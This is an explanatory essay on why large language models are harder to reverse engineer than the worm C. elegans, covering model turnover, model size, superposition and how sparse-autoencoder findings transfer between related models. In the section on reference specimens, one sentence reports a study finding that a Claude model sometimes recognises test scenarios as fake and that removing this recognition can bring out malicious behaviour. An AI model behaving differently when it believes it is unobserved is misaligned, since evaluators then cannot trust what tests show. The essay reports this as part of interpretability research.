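# Ways neural networks are harder to reverse engineer than living organisms

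## What it means to reverse engineer an animal or a neural network

Reverse engineering means working out from a finished system what its parts are, what they do and how they produce its behaviour. Engineers do it to a competitor's engine, or to software whose source code they lack. Biologists do something close to it with animals. They mutate a gene or destroy a cell with a laser and watch what changes, as *Deciphering neural circuits for Caenorhabditis elegans behavior by computations and perturbations* (2019) describes for a roundworm with only 302 neurons. The field of interpretability tries to do the same with artificial neural networks, explaining a network's behaviour by what happens inside it. People make these networks, but in a way that leaves them needing to find out how the networks work.

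### How a language model comes to exist

A language model takes a piece of text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design from 2017 that *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains step by step. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The software then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. A stack of layers revises these vectors, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The vector for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately, and its units are the nearest thing a transformer has to neurons. Each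 layer reads a token's vector and adds its result to it instead of overwriting it, and researchers call this running total the token's residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns each token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

The weights, or parameters, are numbers that determine how strongly the parts of the network affect one another, and they stay the same for every text. The activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular text. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compared the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs.

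Nobody chooses a model's weights, which begin as random numbers. Developers feed in text, the model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. The model makes trillions of these predictions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), has 43 layers and 284 billion weights, and its developer trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026). Developers then train a model further on example instructions with good replies, human ratings of its answers, and problems that reward working through intermediate steps.

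Developers write the training procedure, and training sets the weights. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by some thirty researchers, that in almost all cases the developers do not understand the mechanisms that result. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares the work to gardening, since you can water and weed a tomato plant without any idea of how it works. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers know the hardware, the sequence of matrix multiplications and the training objective, but still cannot predict what the model will be able to do. Even a tiny model can surprise them. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might do it by carrying digits, but the network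 had found a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only afterwards.

### What would count as success

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the system into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. They consider a network's decisions understood if knowledge of the mechanism lets someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some practical goal such as controlling it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a similar target for the worm. In 2023, biologists proposed determining the input-output function of every one of its neurons by systematic perturbation, and then simulating everything the animal does. Nobody has met either standard for a worm or a large language model.

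Researchers have come much closer with small pieces of a network. The best-known case is InceptionV1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed describing it with two units, features and circuits. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents something, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and it sometimes coincides with a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out an identifiable computation.

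The researchers' main example was a family of neurons in an early layer, each of which responds to curved edges at one orientation. They showed that curves appear both in images optimised to excite such a neuron and in the photographs that excite it most. Artificial curves also excite it, but straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly. As a photograph is rotated, the neuron's activation gradually fades and a neighbour in the family becomes active. The incoming weights implement a way to detect curves from shorter curves along a tangent, and the neurons that receive its output detect things like circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand.

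Rebuilding is the most demanding of these tests, because a vague or partly wrong explanation will not produce working weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the handmade neurons with the natural ones on synthetic curves and found that they responded in approximately the same way over a range of radii and orientations. However, Olah and colleagues conceded that they did not know what many smaller weights did and that a curve detector might in rare cases respond to something other than curves. The rebuilt part of the network was also small. In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah put the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood at about 50,000 parameters.

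A weaker but more widely applicable test is to predict the effect of a change. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen if they edit a particular weight, and can check by making the edit.

Reverse engineering a system takes more than a complete list of its parts. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry it out. A cash register, for example, computes sums, its procedure is to add digit by digit and carry when a sum passes nine, and its parts may be cogs or silicon. Biologists have had the full connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, the map of which neurons connect to which, but the paper notes that this was not enough to explain how the worm's nervous system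 produces its behaviour.

### Olah's six advantages, checked against language models

Chris Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), written during the work on InceptionV1, lists six reasons why artificial neural networks looked much easier to reverse engineer than brains, though Olah admitted to knowing little neuroscience. One reason is that a network's weights contain a great deal that a connectome leaves out. All six advantages were true of InceptionV1, but they don't all apply equally well to language models, which have since become the main object of study.

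A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of neurons, with noise, and only until the animal dies or the probe fails. In a neural network, one can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, and record more later. This is largely true of language models. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* recorded from 86 points in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two in every layer, as the model processed 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. Such recording requires the weights, so for a closed model only the developer can do it, unless the developer gives others access.

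A connectome shows that two neurons connect, but not how strongly, or whether one excites or inhibits the other. A neural network's files contain the strength and sign of every connection. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) records that Kimi K3, the largest open-weight release as of July 2026, came with all 2.8 trillion of its weights. But in a later note, Olah points out that a weight means something only to a person who knows what the activations at both ends represent. Transformers add a difficulty that InceptionV1 did not have. Attention recalculates how much one token draws on another for each text, so part of the effective wiring exists only while the model runs.

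Intervening on a neural network is easier than intervening on a brain. Optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on or off, was a major advance in neuroscience. In a network, anyone with the weights can silence a neuron, force it on or rewrite a single connection. Olah's examples were an image generator that stopped drawing trees and a game-playing program that could no longer detect one particular enemy but kept its other skills. With language models, researchers also copy activations from one prompt into another to see which of them carry a given fact. These experiments are still easy to run, but their results can be hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine reports that when researchers switch off one component, others sometimes take over its function, and that editing one part of a model can change how it handles a concept even when there is strong evidence that the concept is located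 in another part. Brains also compensate for damage, so networks are still easier to study this way, though by a smaller margin.

Researchers can all study the same neural network, but no two animals have the same brain, and a neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron will soon lose access to it. Everyone who works on InceptionV1 can look up unit 447 in layer 4c and find the same car detector. Researchers can also return to a network years later with newer tools. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and found curve detectors that the study of single neurons had missed. Different groups can study the same language model too. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* page offers SAEs that OpenMOSS and EleutherAI each trained on the same Meta model,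 though that model has 8 billion weights, a small fraction of Kimi K3's total.

The other two items on the list, weight sharing and optimised inputs, depended more on the fact that InceptionV1 looks at pictures.

### Does weight sharing still shrink the task?

An image network applies the same small detector at every position in the picture. A vertical-edge neuron at the top left and one at the bottom right have identical weights, so a researcher who understands one understands both. Olah estimated that this cuts the number of distinct neurons in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. The early layers of InceptionV1, generously defined, have about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough that a small team could study them one at a time. V1, the first visual area of the human cortex, has about 150 million neurons.

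Transformers also share weights, across the tokens of a text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepts up to a million tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), so this sharing could avoid more duplication than it does in an image network. But it is less of an advantage over a brain. V1 needs separate neurons for separate places in the visual field, and weight sharing means that researchers studying an image network don't have to analyze all of those copies. A person listening to a sentence does not need a new set of neurons for every word, so sharing across tokens mostly avoids duplication that the brain already avoids.

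What counts for the researcher is the number of distinct neurons, and here recent designs have gone the wrong way. Many large models now use a mixture of experts. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains the idea: many separate sub-networks replace the single feed-forward part of a layer, and a gating function sends each token to a few of them. This makes a large model cheap to run, but every expert has its own weights and so its own neurons to study. The dimensions of DeepSeek-V2, which *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026) lists for the purpose of chip design, allow a count. Of its 60 layers, 59 have 162 experts with 1,536 neurons each, and the remaining one has 12,288 neurons:

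59 × 162 × 1,536 + 12,288 ≈ 14.7 million

In DeepSeek-V2, each token passes through only eight experts per layer, or about 737,000 neurons across all layers, but the selection changes from token to token. DeepSeek-V2 dates from 2024, and newer models have more experts. The gating function chooses from 256 experts per layer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 896 in Kimi K3.

The comparison with Olah's figure is a little unfair, since his 1,000 neurons were only those in the early layers, while the 14.7 million are all the neurons in DeepSeek-V2. The model is still several thousand times smaller than a human brain, which has roughly 100 billion neurons. But Olah's practical conclusion that people can simply study every neuron no longer follows. At an hour per neuron and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need six months to study 1,000 neurons and more than 7,000 years to study DeepSeek-V2.

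### Do optimised inputs work on text?

A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs may detect a dog's head, or only an ear, or fur that parts in a certain way, and photographs alone don't always show which. Olah addressed this with feature visualization, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step so that the neuron responds more strongly. Whatever appears in the resulting picture is there because it made the neuron fire. A neuroscientist has no direct way to do this with a living cell.

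The procedure relies on small changes, such as making a pixel slightly darker, which text does not allow because there is no token one per cent of the way from "dog" to "cat". Early attempts optimised the vectors that represent tokens and then substituted the nearest real tokens, which often didn't have the same effect. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, worked with the tokens themselves. Their program starts from random prompts of 12 tokens, uses the gradient (an estimate of how each possible swap would change the neuron's response) to shortlist replacements, tries some of them and keeps the best. It also scores prompts for fluency, because otherwise the search produces gibberish.

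In Pythia-12B, an open model, they found a neuron that responds to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". It responded even more strongly to "i.e. for example", a phrase that hardly anyone writes and that a search through ordinary text did not find. This is the kind of discovery Olah had in mind. But sixty runs from different random starts ended with peak activations ranging from 2.4 to 10.2, and at activations below about 5 the neuron also responded to many prompts unrelated to examples. Someone who had done a single unlucky run could have misunderstood what the neuron does.

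Two years later, the search is better but still unreliable. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested four methods on 486 latents (entries in an SAE's dictionary) from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They found that the gradient is a noisy guide to which swap will help, and that searches from the same starting prompt often get stuck in different places. Their own method first grows several separate groups of prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then begins swapping. It reached higher activations than the standard gradient method on 70.4% of the latents, and three human raters found its prompts easier to interpret. However, the raters were given an explanation of each latent and examples from real text, so their scores show that the prompts matched a known pattern, which is easier than revealing an unknown one. Optimised inputs therefore work on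 text, at least in small models, but they require special methods and repeated runs, and the output needs more interpretation than a picture of a dog's head.

### Four obstacles

Olah's list covers what a researcher can do to a network, and most of it still applies to language models. The difficulties that biologists do not face, or face in a milder form, come from the nature of the networks themselves.

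- Replacement: developers bring out new models and retire old ones within months or a few years, while the worm in the laboratory remains the same species.
- Size: the largest models keep growing, and so does the amount of material that any full account would have to cover.
- Superposition: networks store more features than they have neurons, as overlapping directions, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.
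- Missing anatomy: a network has no organs, cell types or species under which researchers could file what they learn.

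## How often AI models are replaced, and why there is no standard specimen

A newer model from the same developer often overtakes a language model within two or three months, and the developer later switches the older one off. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes enough dates to measure how long both take. Its interpretability team has also written several of the best-known papers on large models, so readers can compare each paper's publication date with the dates its model was overtaken and switched off.

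### How long a Claude model lasts

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives a retirement date for each Claude model the company has withdrawn. Requests to the model fail after that date. Until late 2025, a model's full name also contained a date, as in claude-3-sonnet-20240229. This date identifies the version and can be slightly earlier than the release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, records that Claude Opus 4 came out eight days after the date in its name and Opus 4.5 23 days after. Lifetimes counted from the date in the name can therefore be slightly too long.

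| Model | Date in the name | Retirement | Lifetime in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | February 29, 2024 | July 21, 2025 | 17 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 7, 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June version) | June 20, 2024 | October 28, 2025 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | October 22, 2024 | October 28, 2025 | 12 |
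| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 22, 2024 | February 19, 2026 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 19, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 14, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 |

The median lifetime is 14 months. Lifetimes seem to be getting shorter, since the 2024 models lasted 12 to 25 months and the 2025 models 12 to 14. But the table leaves out two models from late 2025 that still work: Haiku 4.5, which is already 14 months old, and Opus 4.5, which has until January 22, 2027. Anthropic promises to keep its newer models available for at least a year after launch, and it gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring any model. These dates apply to the platforms Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and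 Google's service set their own schedules, so a model may last longer there.

The table also shows that one name can refer to more than one model. Anthropic offered two different models as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only the dates in their full names distinguish them. If a paper reports a result "on Claude 3.5 Sonnet" without the date, readers cannot tell from the name which model was tested.

A model stops being the newest much sooner than it retires. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and the announcement *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) give the launch dates of five successive models in the Opus line:

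| Model | Launch | Days since the previous model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 73 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 42 |
| Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 57 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | 60 |

By contrast, more than a year passed between Opus 3 (March 2024) and Opus 4 (May 2025). Anthropic also updates its other Claude lines often. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list new Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Fable models, all released in the 48 days from September 22 to November 9, 2026.

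Other developers keep a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's release dates, OpenAI followed GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 after 28 days, and GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 after 49. Chinese developers who publish their models' weights are about as fast. Z.ai released GLM-4.6, 4.7, 5 and 5.1 at intervals of 83, 51 and 55 days.

Researchers can also lose access to a model that hasn't been retired. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended access three days later and restored it on July 1. Anyone outside the company who had begun studying the model had to stop for almost three weeks.

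### What was left when the papers appeared

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract many features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from particular prompts to its answers. Two papers from 2026 examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* describes representations of emotions that influence the model's output, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small set of representations that the model can put into words and reason with. The dates of the 2026 papers come from RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a copy of the team's news feed.

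| Paper | Model | Published | Age of the model | Time to retirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Claude 3 Sonnet | May 21, 2024 | 3 months | 14 months |
| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Claude 3.5 Haiku | March 27, 2025 | 5 months | 11 months |
| *Emotion Concepts* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | April 2, 2026 | 6 months | 8 months |
| *Verbalizable Representations* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 6, 2026 | 9 months | 5 months |

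The time left fell from 14 months to 5. Four papers by one team are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on which models the team chose. Still, none of the models had much more than a year left, and newer models overtook them even sooner. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is dated 30 days after *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared. Sonnet 4.6 was already out when the emotions paper appeared, and Sonnet 5 was out by the time of the workspace paper. Claude 3.5 Haiku stayed current for longer, as Anthropic had no newer Haiku until October 2025, more than six months after the paper.

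Some of the delay comes from the methods. To study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues first trained a second network, with 30 million features, to imitate part of Haiku's computation in units more interpretable than neurons. That network fits only Haiku. They found that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Most of the work on this model therefore remained to be done when its best-known study came out, and people outside Anthropic had eleven months to do any of it.

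Outsiders could run only limited tests in those months anyway, because Anthropic does not release the weights of its models. In one experiment, the researchers gave Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completed with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An outsider could check the first answer but could not repeat the swap. Since February 19, 2026, an outsider using Anthropic's own platforms cannot check the first answer either. Anthropic's staff can still do both if they load the old weights. Once a model is retired, outsiders can no longer compare its behaviour with what a paper reports about its insides, or with the behaviour of its successors.

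The published literature also lags behind the models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, 2026), the Claude 3 Sonnet study, appeared as a preprint in a public archive on May 28, 2026, two years after the study was first published and ten months after the model was retired.

### What a stable species gives biology

Someone who starts working on the worm *C. elegans* today will most likely order N2, the standard strain, which came from Bristol. Sydney Brenner used it for his 1974 paper on the worm's genetics, having wanted an animal simple enough for a complete study of its genes and nervous system. Most of the worms are hermaphrodites that fertilise themselves, so the descendants of one worm are nearly identical genetically. They also survive freezing in liquid nitrogen, so a laboratory can thaw a stock decades later. A public stock centre, the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center, sends strains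 to laboratories on request.

Findings about one worm apply to others because each hermaphrodite has the same 302 neurons, in almost the same positions. Biologists have named each one. By 1983, John Sulston and colleagues had traced the cell divisions that lead from the egg to each cell in the body. In 1986, John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Brenner published the wiring of the nervous system, reconstructed from electron microscope images of very thin slices of a few worms. The nervous system had about 5,000 chemical synapses.

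Other people could then use this map for experiments on other worms. Martin Chalfie and colleagues combined it with laser surgery to find out how a worm backs away from a touch near its head. The map showed which neurons might carry the signal from the touch receptors to the motor neurons, and the researchers killed those neurons one type at a time to see which ones the worm needed. The mapped worms did not have to be alive for this, because the same neurons could be found by their position in other worms.

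The old data have stayed useful. In 2019, Steven Cook and colleagues used some of the original microscope images, along with newer ones, to produce more complete wiring diagrams for both sexes. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time with light while recording from others, and measured how signals travel between more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. They could compare the results with the wiring diagram neuron by neuron, and found that the diagram alone did not predict them well, partly because neurons also signal to each other without synapses. The online database WormBase collects decades of laboratory findings about the worm's genes, all from the same species and many from the same strain.

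Even the worm has changed somewhat, because N2 lived in laboratories for years before anyone froze it, and it adapted to them. For example, many wild strains gather in clumps when they feed, but N2 worms mostly feed alone, largely because of a single-gene mutation that arose in the laboratory. For some time biologists thought feeding alone was normal for the species.

A file of weights does not have this problem, and sending a copy to another laboratory costs almost nothing. Neural networks would therefore make better reference specimens than worms if researchers kept working on the same networks.

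### The shared specimens that interpretability has had

InceptionV1 came closest to being a standard specimen for interpretability research. It has roughly 10,000 neurons, and the group around Chris Olah examined thousands of them and sorted those in the first five layers into families. According to *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, by 2021 the group understood thousands of neurons fairly well, knew connections between them, and could use them as a starting point for exploring the rest. Olah could tell by eye which neurons a colleague at another institution had used to make a picture on Twitter, a familiarity much like that of biologists with the worm's neurons.

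But the group then turned most of its attention to language models, as RSS Parrot's copy of the Anthropic feed shows. The team's first papers on transformers date from December 2021. Its main work with sparse autoencoders began in October 2023 on a tiny one-layer transformer and moved to Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. Studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku followed in 2025 and of Sonnet 4.5 in 2026, so the team had four main specimens in less than three years.

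GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has lasted longest as a research subject among language models. It has 124 million weights and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention component). In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They identified 26 heads that account for most of the model's ability to do this. Some detect that "John" is repeated, some suppress the repeated name, and some copy the remaining one to the output.

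Other researchers built on this result, as Chalfie's group built on the worm's wiring. Callum McDougall and colleagues studied a head that had puzzled the earlier group because it lowered the probability of the right answer. They found that it reduces the model's tendency to repeat words that have already appeared in the text, and that it does so in many texts besides sentences about Mary and John. Developers of automatic methods also test whether their programs find the same 26 heads. Anyone can look up head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, just as they can look up a neuron in the worm.

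Pythia is a family of 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, that the non-profit group EleutherAI released in 2023. EleutherAI trained them all on the same collection of text, removing duplicates for eight of them. Unlike GPT-2, Pythia includes copies of each model saved at 154 points in its training. Researchers can therefore study when an ability or a circuit first appears, and whether it appears in both small and large models. The nearest equivalent in worm biology is Sulston's record of how each cell develops from the egg.

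In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for every layer of two sizes of Gemma 2. With it, a student without much computing power can start from an existing dictionary of latents. Cardoso and colleagues still used the smaller of these two models in their 2026 study of optimised prompts. But Google had released Gemma 3 in March 2025, followed in December by a second version of Gemma Scope for Gemma 3. Less than four months later, on April 2, 2026, Google released Gemma 4.

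Researchers leave these specimens mainly because they want to study things that the old models cannot do. A worm from 1974 is as good an example of a worm as one born today, but GPT-2 small is a poor example of a language model in 2026. It cannot hold a useful conversation or work through a hard problem. It also cannot recognise that it is being tested, so researchers could not have used it to discover what *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports about Sonnet 4.5: the model sometimes represents a test scenario as fake or fictional, and removing those representations can bring out malicious behaviour.

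Researchers have strong reasons to switch to new models, even over short periods. On Epoch AI's capability index, Claude 3.5 Haiku scores 127.6, while Opus 4.6, which came out two weeks before Haiku's retirement, scores 155.3. That gap is more than three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two Claude models are not direct equivalents, because Opus was always Anthropic's larger and more expensive line, but a safety researcher in February 2026 had good reason to care more about the new model than about the one that had been studied in detail.

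Whether it is a mistake to keep switching to new models depends on the aim of the research. If the aim is to find general principles of how networks compute, switching wastes a lot of earlier work, because researchers have to learn the basics of each new model before they can ask harder questions. Biologists accepted a worm that is unlike humans in most respects because they could understand it thoroughly. But if the aim is to find out whether a model that millions of people use is safe, a thorough account of a different model is a poor substitute, and researchers have to study new models as they are released. Much interpretability research has both aims, but its funding and urgency come largely from the concern with safety.

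### Are the old models really gone?

Retiring a model does not destroy it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that researchers still have much to learn from past models, especially by comparing them with newer ones. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything at other AI labs, but that someone still has to find a practical way to preserve access to the models.

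Unlike the stock centre, which sends out its frozen worms, Anthropic does not release its models' weights. According to its deprecation page, researchers lose access to retired models "for ongoing and comparative studies". Anthropic withdraws the models because of cost, which it says grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It hopes to make past models available again at some point.

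Anthropic has already kept one model available after retiring it. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Opus 3, formally retired on January 5, 2026, remains open to paying users of the Claude website, and that researchers can apply to use it through the programming interface. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers found its character unusually interesting, and has not promised to treat other models the same way. Even with Opus 3, outsiders can only send prompts and read replies, so they cannot look at its activations.

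The objection mostly doesn't apply to Anthropic's own interpretability team, because the weights are preserved. The team can reload Claude 3 Sonnet at any time and study it with new tools, as others did with InceptionV1. If they rarely do, it is because they would rather spend the time on current models.

For everyone else, open-weight models are a better answer, because a developer can take down the download page but cannot recall the copies people already have. GPT-2 small is still in use seven years after its release, and its availability doesn't depend on any company's budget. The workspace paper's main examples are from Sonnet 4.5, but readouts made with the same technique on open models are on Neuronpedia, where outsiders can examine them.

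Open models used to be much weaker than closed ones, but the gap has shrunk. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5), though the margins of error leave the exact order uncertain. A researcher who wants to study an ability that first appeared in a closed model can probably find it in an open one within half a year, and can then keep that model indefinitely.

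Open models remain available after they are replaced, but that doesn't ensure that researchers keep studying them. They are replaced as quickly as closed models. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, released K2 Thinking in November 2025, K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April and K3 in July. All four are still available, but none has been studied nearly as much as GPT-2 small. Most ready-made tools are for much smaller models, such as Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 8B. No technical obstacle prevents researchers from agreeing to study one strong open model for five years, but they would have to accept that it would be far behind newer models by the end.

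Counting releases may also exaggerate how much changes. Most of the computing power goes into the first stage of training, which produces a base model that predicts text. Developers can repeat the later stages on an old base and give the result a new number. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, on the base model of V3, which had come out a month earlier. It later continued training from that base to make V3.1 and V3.2. Someone who had mapped V3's features would already have known something about each of these models. If several of the five Opus models of 2026 share a base, Opus has changed less than releases every 42 to 73 days suggest.

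Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a new closed model was built on a new base, because developers seldom disclose which base they used. Occasionally there are clues. For example, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*, Haiku 5.5 divides text into tokens differently from Haiku 4.5. A base model learns its vectors for a particular set of tokens, so this change makes a new base more likely, although a developer can also adapt an old base to new tokens.

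Models that share a base can still differ internally. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared a base model with the finished model Anthropic made from it. After the later training, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared in the model's internal representations while it was still reading the user's message, so a researcher who had mapped only the base model would have missed them.

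## How much of what is learned about one model holds for the next

Frequent replacement of models sets researchers back little if what they learn about one model is also true of the next. Biologists depend on findings carrying over from one animal to another, as Chalfie's group did when it applied a map of a few dead worms to living ones. Two neural networks may be nearly identical, or may share little beyond their general design. A developer can compress a model, fine-tune it, train it for longer, train the same design again from new random weights, or build a larger version, and a competitor can build a separate model. Findings carry over less well to models later in this list.

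Most tests on closely related models use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers apply an SAE trained on one model to a related model and measure how well its dictionary still fits, mainly by explained variance and added loss. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures. Added loss is how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. An added loss of 0.1 means the model assigns roughly 10% less probability to the correct token.

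### Compressed copies

People compress models to make them cheaper to run, for example by pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned half the weights in the attention and feed-forward parts of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of its input, then removed the weights with the lowest scores. They applied existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the intact models to the pruned ones, and trained new SAEs on the pruned models for comparison.

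In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the old SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's residual stream, and the new SAE explained 88.3%. The gap was wider for the attention output (80.2% against 85.9%) and widest for the feed-forward output (63.1% against 75.0%). The old SAE did better on some other tests. One checks whether changing latents can alter a single fact about something, such as which country a city is in, without changing other facts. On this test, the old SAE for the feed-forward output did better on all six kinds of fact. An SAE made for the pruned model ought to have the advantage, so the new SAEs may just have been less well trained.

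These results suggest that a dictionary still works fairly well after the model is pruned. Gupte and colleagues did not test quantisation, another common kind of compression, which stores each weight less precisely.

### Fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning matters more for turnover, because developers can make several releases from one base model. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on the base version of Mistral-7B and another on its chat version, both at layer 16, and then applied each to the other version. The table compares their results for the chat model with those for the residual stream of the pruned Gemma model. The SAEs differ in size and in the number of latents they use, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

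| Model tested | Text | Variance explained by the old SAE | Variance explained by the model's own SAE | Added loss, old SAE | Added loss, own SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pruned Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary text | 86.7% | 88.3% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Mistral-7B chat version | Ordinary text | 60.9% | 69.2% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B chat version | The model's own replies | 49.7% | 54.4% | 0.33 | 0.30 |

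The Mistral figures exclude a small number of tokens with extremely large activations, mostly markers for the start of a text and line breaks. These are under 1% of all tokens, but including them cut the variance that the base SAE explained from 60.9% to 32.2%. After further training on only 5 million tokens, the base SAE explained 65.4%, close to the 69.4% explained by an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. The method failed on one model, the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differed more than usual.

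Google relied on this result for its own tools. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by starting from the SAEs for the base versions and continuing to train them on conversations, including replies that the Gemma models had written. This choice is a sign of confidence in the earlier finding but not a new measurement of it.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) compares six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using SAEs at three depths in each. The comparison separates the effect of new text from the effect of new weights. When the base model read conversations instead of ordinary text, the variance that its SAE failed to explain rose by about 5%. When the chat model read the same conversations, the unexplained variance rose by another 2–3%. Most of the deterioration therefore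 came from the text. The Qwen models showed hardly any deterioration, which the researchers attribute to the many conversations in Qwen's original training data.

The result also extends to Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts with masked tokens and fills them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the model's base and instruction-tuned versions at six layers, then inserted both sets into the instruction-tuned version. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two sets explained nearly the same share of variance and increased the loss by nearly the same amount. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base SAE increased the loss more than the instruction-tuned SAE did, and by much more when the model was replying to instructions.

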